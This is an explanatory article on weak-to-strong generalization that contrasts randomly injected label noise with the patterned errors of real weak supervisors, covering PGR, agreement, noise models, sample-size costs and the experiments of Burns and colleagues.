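# Simulated label noise versus genuine weak-model errors in tests of weak-to-strong theory

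## Training a strong model on wrong labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model trains on labels produced by a less capable model and becomes more accurate than that model. Standard training penalizes the capable model for departing from any label, even a wrong one, so the source of the improvement is not obvious. Several theories try to explain it. Some tests of these theories use labels from a real weak model, while others flip a random share of the true labels. Both methods can produce the same number of wrong labels, but the errors fall on different inputs, which often changes how much the capable model improves.

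### The weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling

The usual form of the experiment comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023). They take a small language model already trained on a large body of general text and fine-tune it (train it further) on true labels for one task. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels a new set of examples, and its predictions are called weak labels. Next, they fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune a copy of the larger model on true labels. The accuracy of that copy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the larger model can do the task when its training labels are correct.

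Developers steer language models partly by having people rate their outputs and training the models to produce more of what people rate highly. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones, but a person rating a million lines of complicated code often cannot. The experiment is meant as an analogy for this situation, with the weak supervisor standing in for the person and the student for the system that the person can no longer check. Because the tasks have known answers, researchers can measure how far the student surpasses its supervisor. They hope the larger student model already has a good grasp of the task from its earlier training, so that even poor labels are enough to bring it out.

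When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, the student typically closed about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own ceiling on language tasks. On a harder task, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually closed only about a tenth of the gap. Their paper lists two ways in which the experiment differs from humans supervising a stronger model. First, the training text of large models already contains human-level answers to many of the test tasks, which may make the ability easier to bring out. Second, a future system trained on human writing will probably predict human mistakes very well, while today's students have had little reason to learn how a small model goes wrong. If so, the student is less likely to copy its supervisor's errors in the experiment than in the situation it represents.

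### Performance gap recovered, and agreement

Researchers usually report the result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right on 60% of test inputs, the student on 75%, and the strong ceiling is 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student scores 0 if it only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its supervisor.

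PGR and the gain in accuracy can rank students differently. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, as a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy. One student had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7%, a gain of about 4 points and a PGR of 0.58. A stronger student had a ceiling of 74.9% and reached 64.2%. It gained almost 8 points, but its PGR was 0.42 because its ceiling was further above the supervisor's accuracy.

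Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still uses PGR, in this case to score a search for better training methods. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, reached 0.97 after five more days. Both the weak and strong models were small, and a trial of the approach on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training produced no statistically significant improvement.

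PGR is calculated from accuracy alone, so it doesn't distinguish mistakes the student shares with the supervisor from mistakes of its own. Researchers therefore also measure agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose again that the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student 75%, on a task with two classes. If the student keeps all of the supervisor's correct answers and fixes its errors on 15% of inputs, it repeats the errors on another 25%, and agreement is 85%. At the other extreme, the student fixes all of the supervisor's errors but makes new ones on 25% of inputs, where the supervisor was right, and agreement is 35%. PGR is 0.5 in both cases.

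Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so their agreement should be compared with the level expected by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will agree on at least 81% of inputs. With two classes, the agreement expected by chance is the product of the two accuracies plus the product of the two error rates. For the 60% supervisor and the 75% student, this is 0.45 + 0.10, or 55%, so 85% agreement is well above chance and 35% is well below it.

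### Kinds of wrong label

How much of the supervisor's error a student repeats depends on the kind of error. The table shows eight invented film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. Each of the last four columns gives one labelling procedure's chance of mislabelling each review, and the chances in each column add up to an expected two wrong labels out of eight.

| Review | True label | Uniform noise | Class-conditional noise | Instance-dependent errors | Weak model |
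|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incredible acting. | positive | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2. An incredible film. | positive | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3. Slow at first, then incredible. | positive | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4. A horrible villain, played to perfection. | positive | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 5. Horrible acting. | negative | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6. A horrible film. | negative | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
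| 7. Good music, horrible script. | negative | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8. Incredible that anyone paid for this. | negative | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability, regardless of the review or its true class. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes it as a coin toss for each example, where heads flips the label and has a fixed probability below one half. At one half, a binary label carries no information. One round of tosses might flip the labels of reviews 2 and 7, and the next might flip those of reviews 4 and 5. The number of flips also varies, so a researcher who wants exactly two wrong labels picks two reviews at random and flips their labels.

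Class-conditional noise has one flip probability for each true class. In the table, it flips the labels of positive reviews four times as often as those of negative ones, but all reviews within a class are equally likely to be mislabeled. "An incredible film" is as likely to get the wrong label as the line about the villain. Theorists usually require the two probabilities to add up to less than one, so one of them may exceed one half. Uniform noise is the special case in which the two are equal. Either kind is called injected noise when a researcher produces it by flipping true labels.

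With instance-dependent errors, the probability of a wrong label depends on the input. The column in the table might describe a hurried human annotator who mislabels 10% of plain reviews and 40% of those with mixed or ironic wording. Theories of such errors restrict these probabilities. Under Massart noise, every input's flip probability is at most some fixed bound below one half. Tsybakov noise lets the probability come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that such inputs are rare.

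The last column belongs to a weak model that calls a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses these two rules as an example of very coarse supervision, and a small trained model that relied on the same two words would behave the same way. The weak model always gets reviews 4 and 8 wrong. After training, the input determines the label, so the chance of an error on a given review is either 0 or 1. A chance of 1 is higher than either Massart or Tsybakov noise allows.

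Class-conditional noise does not fit the weak model's errors either, because they always fall on the same reviews. Counting errors by class would not reveal this, since the weak model mislabels a quarter of the positive reviews and a quarter of the negative ones, the same as the average rates in the uniform column.

A student can learn to predict fixed errors because they follow a pattern. Any new review that uses "incredible" sarcastically will get the same wrong label. Such errors are imitable. A student can memorize a randomly flipped label on review 2, but that doesn't help it predict whether the next review's label will be flipped. Whether an error is imitable depends on the student as well as the supervisor. Lang and colleagues describe a student that sees only which words occur in a text. It can reproduce the two rules perfectly, including their mistakes, by putting large weights on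 "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring everything else. A student trained on the same labels, but with a richer representation of whole sentences, improved on the rules.

Researchers disagree on what to call weak-model errors. Burns and colleagues call them instance-dependent. Lang and colleagues consider that term arguably inappropriate, since the errors are not random once the input is known. Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies how much of the input the noise model uses. The full text of a review determines whether the weak model mislabels it. But if the noise model uses only a summary, such as the weak model's confidence, the errors look random again, because reviews with the same summary can have right or wrong labels.

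A method from the Anthropic search, described by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, treats weak-model errors as random. It estimates the error rates from a few features of each example, including the weak model's confidence and whether the strong model favors the same label, and then corrects the labels. The method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, but on Claude Sonnet 4 the gain was half a point, within measurement noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strong model's own preferences, which were too faint on that data to correct many labels. Treating weak-model errors as random can thus be a useful approximation, but how good it is depends on the features.

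### Matched error rates

The four procedures in the table produce the same share of wrong labels and differ only in which labels are wrong, so any difference between students has to come from that choice. Matching the error rate also makes PGR easy to compare, because the weak accuracy and the strong ceiling are the same for every set of labels and only the student's accuracy can change the score. Burns and colleagues built sets of this kind by starting from true labels and flipping them until the error rate equalled that of a given weak model. They flipped the labels of random examples in one set and of the longest examples in another.

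Matching the error rate of random noise to that of a weak model takes some care. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) compares the labels of an image classifier with 90% accuracy to random noise on a dataset with ten classes. The random procedure keeps a label with 90% probability and otherwise draws one of the ten classes, including the original. One redrawn label in ten is therefore correct, so about 9% of the random labels are wrong, compared with 10% of the classifier's. The gap would be larger with fewer classes; with two, only 5% of the random labels would be wrong.

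A supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well its student will do. Goel and colleagues note that two models that are each right half the time may fail on completely different inputs, and a student may be well placed to correct one of them but not the other. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a numerical example for models that predict quantities, where error is the average squared distance from the truth. The weak supervisors have the same average error, 5, in two constructed cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the large part of the supervisors' error. The student learns that part if it can represent it; otherwise, training filters it out.

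### Three meanings of "simulated"

Papers in this literature use the word "simulated" for nearly opposite things. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, simulated errors are random flips of the final labels. The benchmark also includes more realistic noise, such as the labels of a single annotator wherever that person disagreed with the final verdict. In *Strength from Weakness*, the "simulated noisy labeler" is the image classifier, an auxiliary network whose mistakes depend on the picture, and random flips are the alternative. Burns and colleagues use "simulate" to mean that the student predicts the supervisor's answers. They call weak labels "perfectly simulatable" when the student can reproduce them, and random flips are the standard case of labels that it cannot simulate at all.

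"Simulation" is also used more loosely to describe the whole experiment. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a weak model "simulates human supervision", but the labels come from a real model and none are flipped. Using "injected noise" for flipped labels and "imitable errors" for predictable errors avoids the confusion.

### What a gain under injected noise could show

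Injected noise is convenient for testing a theory because it is easy to generate, the researcher can set the error rate exactly, and the mathematics of random flips is well developed. Suppose a theory holds that students outperform their supervisors because wrong labels follow no consistent pattern and cancel out over many examples. A researcher flips a quarter of the labels at random and trains a student on them. If the student is far more accurate than its labels, the experiment has confirmed a prediction that could have failed.

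But the coin tosses also supplied the condition that the theory needs, which is that errors cancel. The experiment tests whether the student improves when errors cancel, but not whether a real weak model's errors do cancel. A student that isn't misled by random flips on reviews 2 and 7 may still learn from the keyword model that sarcasm is praise. Burns and colleagues raise the same concern about their own flipped labels. They say it is trivial to find error structures, such as random noise, from which students generalize well, but that these are very unlike the errors people will make when they supervise stronger systems.

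## Why randomly flipped labels average out

A student can become far more accurate than its randomly flipped labels because correct labels usually outnumber wrong ones among similar inputs. Suppose film reviews come in groups of 101, and the reviews in a group are so alike that they share a true label and the student gives them all the same answer. To match as many training labels as possible, the student has to give each group its most common label. If each label is correct with probability 0.6, independently of the others, a group has about 61 correct labels on average and rarely fewer than 51. The most common label is then correct in about 98% of groups, so the student is wrong on about 2% of reviews even though about 40% of its training labels were wrong.

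The same 40% error rate can also come from concentrated errors, with every label wrong in 40% of the groups and every label right in the rest. Every vote is then unanimous, and the student is wrong on 40% of reviews, just like its labels. Larger groups don't help, whereas with independent errors and 1,001 reviews per group the vote would almost never fail. The keyword model's errors are concentrated this way because it gives every sarcastic "incredible" the same wrong label.

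### The probability of a noisy label

Training a neural network has an effect similar to counting votes, because it moves the network's output for an input towards the share of positive labels among inputs that the network treats alike. How well a student learns from noisy labels therefore depends on how probable each label is for a given input.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the standard model of uniform noise. Its example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers by searching luggage. The official sometimes misses a smuggler's contraband, or catches an innocent traveler whose bag contains contraband hidden by someone else. The model assumes that these mistakes are independent and equally likely for every traveler. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) analyzed the class-conditional version, in which the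 official can miss smugglers more often than he accuses innocent travelers.

Let r1 be the probability that a true label of 1 becomes a 0, and r0 the probability that a true 0 becomes a 1. Let p stand for P(y = 1 | x), the probability that the true label is 1 given the input x. A noisy label of 1 can come about in two ways. Either the true label is 1 and survives, which has probability (1 − r1)·p, or the true label is 0 and flips, which has probability r0·(1 − p). Adding the two gives

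P(noisy label = 1 | x) = (1 − r1)·p + r0·(1 − p) = (1 − r1 − r0)·p + r0

The derivation assumes that the probability of a flip depends only on the input's true class. Otherwise r1 and r0 would vary with x, so no single pair of rates would describe the labels.

When the input determines the true label, p is either 1 or 0. The noisy label is then 1 with probability 1 − r1 if the true label is 1, and with probability r0 if the true label is 0. If r1 and r0 are both below one half, the more probable noisy label is correct for every input. In the class-conditional column of the table of reviews, r1 is 0.4 and r0 is 0.1, so positive reviews get the label "positive" 60% of the time and negative reviews get it 10% of the time. Under uniform noise, r1 = r0 = e, so the probabilities of a noisy 1 are 1 − e and e.

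*Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) derives the same expression for the probabilities that a trained classifier estimates. A student that has fitted the noisy labels well will therefore give a clearly positive review only a 60% chance of being positive. This doesn't reduce its accuracy, which depends only on whether the more probable answer is right. But a student that sampled its answers from these probabilities would reproduce the noise.

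The usual requirement, that r1 and r0 add up to less than one, is weaker. If r1 = 0.6 and r0 = 0.1, positive reviews get the label "positive" only 40% of the time, and a majority vote gets all of them wrong. The two classes are still distinguishable, because negative reviews get that label only 10% of the time. Natarajan and colleagues show that moving the cut-off from one half to (1 − r1 + r0)/2, which is 25% here, restores the right answers. Setting this cut-off requires knowing the flip rates or tuning, and ordinary training on the noisy labels includes neither.

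Unequal rates also cause trouble when the input leaves the true label uncertain. With r1 = 0.4 and r0 = 0.1, a review that has a 70% chance of being positive gets a noisy positive label with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.1, or 45%, so the student will call it negative. The student will call a review positive only if its chance of being positive is at least 80%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, cite a formula for how much this can raise the error rate. With unlimited data and both rates below one half, the noise multiplies the lowest achievable error rate by up to 1 + 2|r1 − r0| / (1 − 2·max(r1, r0)), which is 4 in this example. If the input always determines the label, the lowest achievable error rate is zero and stays zero with the noise. Uniform noise adds nothing in either case, because the factor is then 1.

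With more than two classes, the right label can remain the most common one under much heavier uniform noise. For K classes, the share of wrong labels must stay below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes. Priebe and colleagues prove that below this limit, neural networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, without any correction for noise, provided their estimated label probabilities converge to the true ones. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy fell slowly until the noise came close to the limit.

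All of this requires the right label to be the more common one for each kind of input, and an average error rate below one half doesn't guarantee that. Angluin and Laird give an example with two inputs, a and b, where the correct answer is "yes" for both. Input a comes up 10% of the time and its label is wrong with probability 0.6. Input b comes up 90% of the time and its label is wrong with probability 0.48. The correct rule disagrees with the 49.2% of labels that are wrong overall, but a rule that answers "yes" only for b disagrees with 47.2% of labels. A learner that minimizes disagreement will choose this wrong rule, and more data will make that choice more certain.

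### What the noise costs in data

Random flips make good and bad rules harder to tell apart. Suppose a rule is wrong on a share d of inputs, and the labels have uniform noise at rate e. The rule disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is intact, or when the rule is right and the label has flipped. Its rate of disagreement is

d·(1 − e) + (1 − d)·e = e + d·(1 − 2e)

A rule with more true errors always disagrees with more of the noisy labels, so the noise doesn't change the ranking of rules. Diochnos points out that this holds even if none of the available rules is perfect. A student that can learn only simple rules will still find the best of them if it has enough labels, and so reach its strong ceiling.

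This guarantee applies to a learner that counts disagreements. Practical training methods minimize a smoother penalty instead, and some lose the guarantee. Natarajan and colleagues mention a proof by Long and Servedio that random flips can defeat a family of boosting methods, which build a classifier by adding up many simple rules.

The ranking of the rules stays the same, but random flips multiply the differences between their disagreement rates by 1 − 2e, where e is the probability that a label is flipped. With correct labels, a perfect rule disagrees with none of them and a rule with 10% errors disagrees with 10%. With 40% noise, they disagree with 40% and 42%, so the gap is one fifth as wide. Because the sampling error of a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, detecting this gap takes about 25 times as many labels, or 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many in general.

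| Flip rate e | Remaining gap, 1 − 2e | Labels needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

The same factor appears in Angluin and Laird's bound on sample size. To choose from N rules, one of them perfect, and end up with an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

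2·ln(2N/δ) / (ε²·(1 − 2e)²)

labels. Laird had already found a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The factors in the table are approximate for any particular student, but the vote among similar reviews gives much the same picture. With 20% noise, nine labels per group are enough for the vote to be right 98% of the time, compared with 101 labels at 40% noise. A student with few labels and heavy noise can therefore fall well short of its ceiling even though the errors are random.

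### Neural networks with a hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that averaging works in neural image classifiers even when correct labels are a small minority. They kept every training image with its correct label and added copies with labels drawn at random from all the classes. This lowers the share of correct labels without reducing their number. The results were essentially the same when they added new images instead of copies.

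"Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise" reports training networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with up to 100 random labels for each correct one. Some random labels are right by luck, so at the highest noise level about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 if all of them had been random. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, still classified 91% of test images correctly, while a perceptron, which has a single layer, managed 40%. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 101 layers reached 85% with ten random labels for each correct one. Larger networks generally withstood noise better.

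Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favored particular wrong classes, using MNIST with 20 random labels for each correct one. When the random labels are spread evenly across the ten digits, the right digit gets about 14% of all labels and each wrong digit about 9.5%. They then shifted the random labels towards certain wrong digits, in steps, until the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one. In one version, they favored the digits a network most easily confuses with the right one. In the others, they favored the least confusable digits or followed a random order.

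In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the leading wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one, and then dropped. The vote among similar inputs behaves the same way because its result depends only on which label is most common, and the vote is tied when the two digits are equally frequent. Using confusable digits as the wrong labels reduced accuracy slightly less than using digits in a random order.

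The noise depended on the class of the digit but not on the particular image. A badly written 4 was no more likely to get the label 9 than a clear one, whereas a weak model would probably mislabel the badly written one every time. The correct label was also the most likely one for every image, except at the end point. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about weak-model errors, and its relevance to human errors is disputed.

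The amount of data the networks needed grew with the noise about as fast as the theory predicts. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the convolutional network needed about 2,000 correctly labeled images with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty. With α random labels per correct one, the right label's lead over each wrong one is 1/(1 + α), so the total number of labels should grow in proportion to (1 + α)². One label in every 1 + α comes from the original correct set, so that set should grow in proportion to 1 + α. Going from 10 to 50 random labels raises 1 + α from 11 to 51, a factor of 4.6, and the observed increase was about fivefold.

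Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the averaging happens during training. A network trains on a batch of examples at a time, adjusting its weights by the average of the changes that would reduce the error on each example. The changes due to random labels roughly cancel, while those due to correct labels add up. If so, larger batches should help, and accuracy under noise did improve as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256. They then imitated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the training penalty. Accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased, because the noise made the useful part of each adjustment smaller without changing its direction.

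### Random flips and weak-model errors with unlimited labels

Random flips and weak-model errors differ most sharply when labels are unlimited and the student can learn any rule. Suppose each input determines its true label, and uniform noise flips 40% of the labels. For every input, 60% of the labels are still right, so the rule that best fits the labels predicts the true label every time. The student therefore reaches 100% accuracy, which is also its strong ceiling, and PGR is 1.

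Now suppose the labels come from a weak model that is wrong on 40% of inputs. It gives the same wrong label every time it sees one of those inputs, so they have no correct labels to outnumber the wrong ones. The rule that best fits the labels is the weak model itself. Lang and colleagues note that one would expect a powerful enough student to reproduce it exactly, including its errors, which would give a PGR of 0.

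Under uniform noise, even the best rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and Angluin and Laird use this disagreement to estimate an unknown noise rate. With the weak model's labels, the student's disagreement falls to zero, so the same method would estimate a noise rate of zero even though 40% of the labels are wrong.

Real students do outperform their weak supervisors, as GPT-4 did when it closed about half of the gap on language tasks. A student can only do this if something keeps it from fitting the weak labels perfectly, whether a limit on the rules it can learn, the features through which it sees the input, or the way it is trained. One way is to stop training early, before the student has learned its supervisor's errors. According to *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), early stopping is necessary in a theory that trains the student on the entire distribution of weak labels, but the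 student can improve without it when the number of labels is finite.

A shortage of labels can be enough by itself for a student to outperform its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows this for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The student has the same features as its supervisor and trains until it fits every weak label exactly. Each label gives one equation for the supervisor's weights, so with as many labels as weights, the student typically ends up with the same weights as the supervisor. With fewer labels, many sets of weights fit, and training selects the smallest. The student then loses part of what the supervisor learned correctly as well as part of its error. It outperforms the supervisor only with an intermediate number of labels, when it loses more of the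 error than of the correct part.

More randomly flipped labels thus bring the student closer to the truth, but more labels from a weak model may bring it closer to the weak model. When Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than its supervisor, extra labels hurt it in some settings and help it in others. But they point to a similar pattern that Busbridge and colleagues reported in large language models in 2025: past a certain number of labels from a weaker model, the student's advantage shrank towards zero, even though the student was still much more capable than the weaker model.

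## Experiments with equal error rates and different errors

If random flips average out and a weak model's errors do not, students trained on the two kinds of labels should differ in accuracy even when the error rates are equal. Burns and colleagues tested this on language models in an appendix to their original weak-to-strong paper (December 2023). Their three experiments were the first to directly compare injected noise with weak-model errors in that setting.

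Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar contrast in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, though they did not match the error rates. They trained BERT, an early language model, to sort news texts by topic. Uniform noise in 70% of the labels of an English dataset lowered accuracy by about 10%. In a Hausa dataset labeled by keyword rules, about half the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%. But the English training set had 108,000 texts and the Hausa set 2,045, so the random errors had far more chance to average out, which could explain part of the result.

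### Linear students on science questions

Burns and colleagues began with a setting in which the student can copy its supervisor exactly. They had models judge whether proposed answers to science questions from the SciQ dataset were correct. A mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family turned each question and answer into a long list of numbers, called features. Burns and colleagues kept these features fixed and trained only a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold.

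Each supervisor saw only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features, while the student saw all of them. Each supervisor trained on 10,000 questions with true labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. A student can reproduce any of these supervisors by giving zero weight to the features the supervisor lacked. For comparison, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped true labels for the same 13,000 questions until their accuracy matched each supervisor's.

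| Features the supervisor saw | Accuracy of the labels | Correct labels that 13,000 randomly flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57.6% | about 300 |
| 30 | 70.0% | about 2,100 |
| 100 | 75.8% | about 3,500 |
| 300 | 80.3% | about 4,800 |
| 1,000 | 84.5% | about 6,200 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying 13,000 by (1 − 2e)², the factor by which random flips at rate e reduce the value of a label.

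Students trained on a supervisor's labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisor. On test questions, they agreed with the supervisor much more often than it was right, so they repeated many of its mistakes. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the students had a limited number of labels and training mildly penalized large weights.

Students trained on randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than their labels. Random flips also limit how often a student can agree with the test labels, because the student cannot predict which ones are flipped. If the labels are 70% accurate and the student is 85% accurate, they should match on 64% of questions by chance, and even a perfect student would match only 70% of the labels. Agreement above the labels' accuracy is therefore a sign that the student copied errors, and random flips can produce it only by chance.

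When labels are 57.6% accurate, the student learns from the equivalent of only about 300 correct labels. Burns and colleagues therefore expect good recovery from random errors only "with enough data".

### Random flips on top of a supervisor's errors

Burns and colleagues then combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips, at rates from 1% to 10%, to the labels of the supervisor with 300 features. The student trained on these labels recovered roughly the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, about 80%, but did not exceed it.

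Flipping 10% of the supervisor's labels at random lowers their accuracy from 80.3% to 74.2%. The flips make 8.0% of all labels wrong that had been right, and accidentally correct another 2.0%. For any given question, though, the supervisor's answer is still nine times as likely as the opposite answer. A student that learns the more probable label therefore learns the supervisor's answer, whether or not it is true. Averaging undoes both the errors and the corrections that the flips introduced.

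If a researcher used the accuracy of the noisy labels as the baseline and the strong ceiling were 87%, this student's gain from 74.2% to 80.3% would give a respectable PGR of 0.48. Yet the student had learned nothing that the 300-feature supervisor had not. When labels contain both kinds of error, a gain in accuracy may come entirely from removing the random errors.

Adding random label flips also failed to help in ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole student. Burns and colleagues tried it to keep students from copying their supervisors. The students reproduced the weak labels less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate.

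The linear experiment covers two extremes, random errors and the errors of a 300-feature classifier. A real weak supervisor's errors are more predictable than random ones, but they may be harder for the student to copy than the classifier's, because the supervisor doesn't compute its answers from a subset of the student's own features. Burns and colleagues needed a comparison that included real errors to find out where they fall between these extremes.

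### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

For the second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole language models on six sets of labels for each task. One set came from a real weak supervisor. They made each of the other five by flipping as many true labels as the weak supervisor had got wrong. The table lists the sets and what a student would have to learn to repeat each set's errors on new inputs.

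| Label set | Which labels are wrong | What a student needs in order to repeat the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the weak model gets wrong | A way to predict the weak model's answers |
| Random | A random selection | Nothing helps, since there is no pattern |
| Longest prompts | Those of the inputs with the most characters | The right answer and the input's length |
| Shortest prompts | Those of the inputs with the fewest characters | The right answer and the input's length |
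| Ceiling model unsure | Those on which the ceiling model is least confident | The right answer to questions the ceiling model finds hard |
| Ceiling model confidently right | Those the ceiling model answers correctly with most confidence | The right answer to questions the ceiling model finds easy |

Burns and colleagues intended the sets to include pure noise, bias that is easy to learn, bias that is hard to learn, and bias that works against the student. Flipping the labels of long inputs creates an easy bias, because a language model can easily tell how long a text is. Flipping labels where the ceiling model is unsure seems to create a hard bias, because to repeat those errors the student would have to work out the right answer to a difficult question and then give the opposite. Where the ceiling model is confidently right, the student can probably find the right answer easily, so flipped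 labels consistently train it to contradict what it knows.

They report PGR for three tasks, identified only as 4, 6 and 12 because they withheld the names. They show the results in bar charts without printed values, but conclude that PGR "can vary wildly" between label sets of the same accuracy and that students generalize well from some of these sets, including those with random flips.

A student can be less accurate than its labels if it applies a pattern in their errors to too many inputs. Suppose the labels are wrong on only the longest 30% of inputs and the strong ceiling is 90%. A student that reverses its answers on exactly those inputs, and is right on the rest, scores 70% and has a PGR of 0. If it reverses its answers on the longest 40% instead, it scores 60% and has a PGR of −0.5.

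The students also learned differently over the course of training. Burns and colleagues tracked how often the student agreed with the weak labels over two passes through the data, separately for inputs where those labels were right and where they were wrong. With a real weak supervisor, the student often generalized well at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. When the labels were flipped on the longest prompts, it learned the errors much faster. When they were flipped at random, it often kept improving and did not learn to reproduce the wrong labels.

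The gap between a student trained on random flips and one trained on weak-model errors depends on when training stops. More training tends to help one student and harm the other, so a researcher who stops early may find only a small difference. Two comparisons with identical labels could disagree only because they stopped training at different points.

Burns and colleagues knew the true labels when they chose which ones to flip, which makes it harder to say what caused the differences. A weak model usually gets an input wrong because it lacks some knowledge or skill, but the labels for long prompts are wrong because a researcher reversed the right answers. No weak model would answer every short question correctly and every long one incorrectly. These sets show that the pattern of errors matters, but they are poor substitutes for a weak supervisor.

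The format of the labels may also have differed. Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor's labels as they did in their main experiments, where each label is a probability, such as 0.55 for "correct". The other five sets started from true labels, which are 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues found that their weak models were usually well calibrated, meaning that a label of 0.55 is right about 55% of the time. Many of a weak model's wrong labels therefore give the wrong answer a probability well below 1, while every flipped label gives it a probability of 1. This should make flips more harmful. But probabilities carry more information about how the supervisor answers, which could make the supervisor easier to copy, so the net effect is unclear. The linear experiment avoids the problem because all of its labels were 0 or 1.

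### Writing the weak label into the prompt

Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will improve on that supervisor less. The six label sets don't test this cleanly, because they change which labels are wrong as well as how easy the errors are to copy. The third experiment kept the supervisor's labels and changed only the prompts. Each prompt ended with a sentence that gave the weak model's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked the student what it thought, so the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly by repeating that one word.

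With plain training, the average PGR across tasks was 0.002 ± 0.003, so the students gained essentially nothing over their supervisor. On the same kind of task without the added sentence, PGR was about 0.2. Adding the sentence had not changed the number of wrong labels or which inputs were mislabeled. The drop in PGR is therefore strong evidence that students in the original experiments improved partly because their supervisor's errors were hard for them to predict.

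Burns and colleagues also trained students with a confidence loss, which encourages a student to trust its own predictions even when the labels contradict them. It replaces the weak label with a mixture:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The weight α rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the weak label is 0 and one of the largest students answers 1, the target is 0.75 once α reaches its maximum, so training pushes the student towards its own answer instead of the label.

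On the original tasks, the confidence loss raised PGR to about 0.8. With the label in the prompt, the average was only 0.046 ± 0.108. The spread is large because the confidence loss still produced a noticeable gain on several tasks, though it failed on most.

A likely reason is that the method relies on the student's answers differing from the supervisor's. At the start of training α is close to zero, so the student learns almost entirely from the weak labels. If it learns to repeat the word in the prompt during this period, its answer becomes the same as the supervisor's. The two parts of the mixture are then the same, and the confidence loss reinforces the copying. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would account for the contrast with the original tasks.

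The experiment is deliberately extreme. People who supervise an advanced model will not write their verdict into every prompt, so their mistakes will be harder to copy than the ones in this experiment, though possibly much easier to copy than a small language model's. The two conditions give a range, from about 0.2 to zero with plain training, but little evidence of where human supervision would fall within it.

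### Comparisons on newer models

All three experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, which share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset. A supervisor from another family might make errors that are easier or harder for the student to copy. Repeating the experiments on other models would help settle this, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the six-set comparison on language models from 2025 or 2026. Several researchers have compared random and patterned errors in other ways, and most found random errors less harmful.

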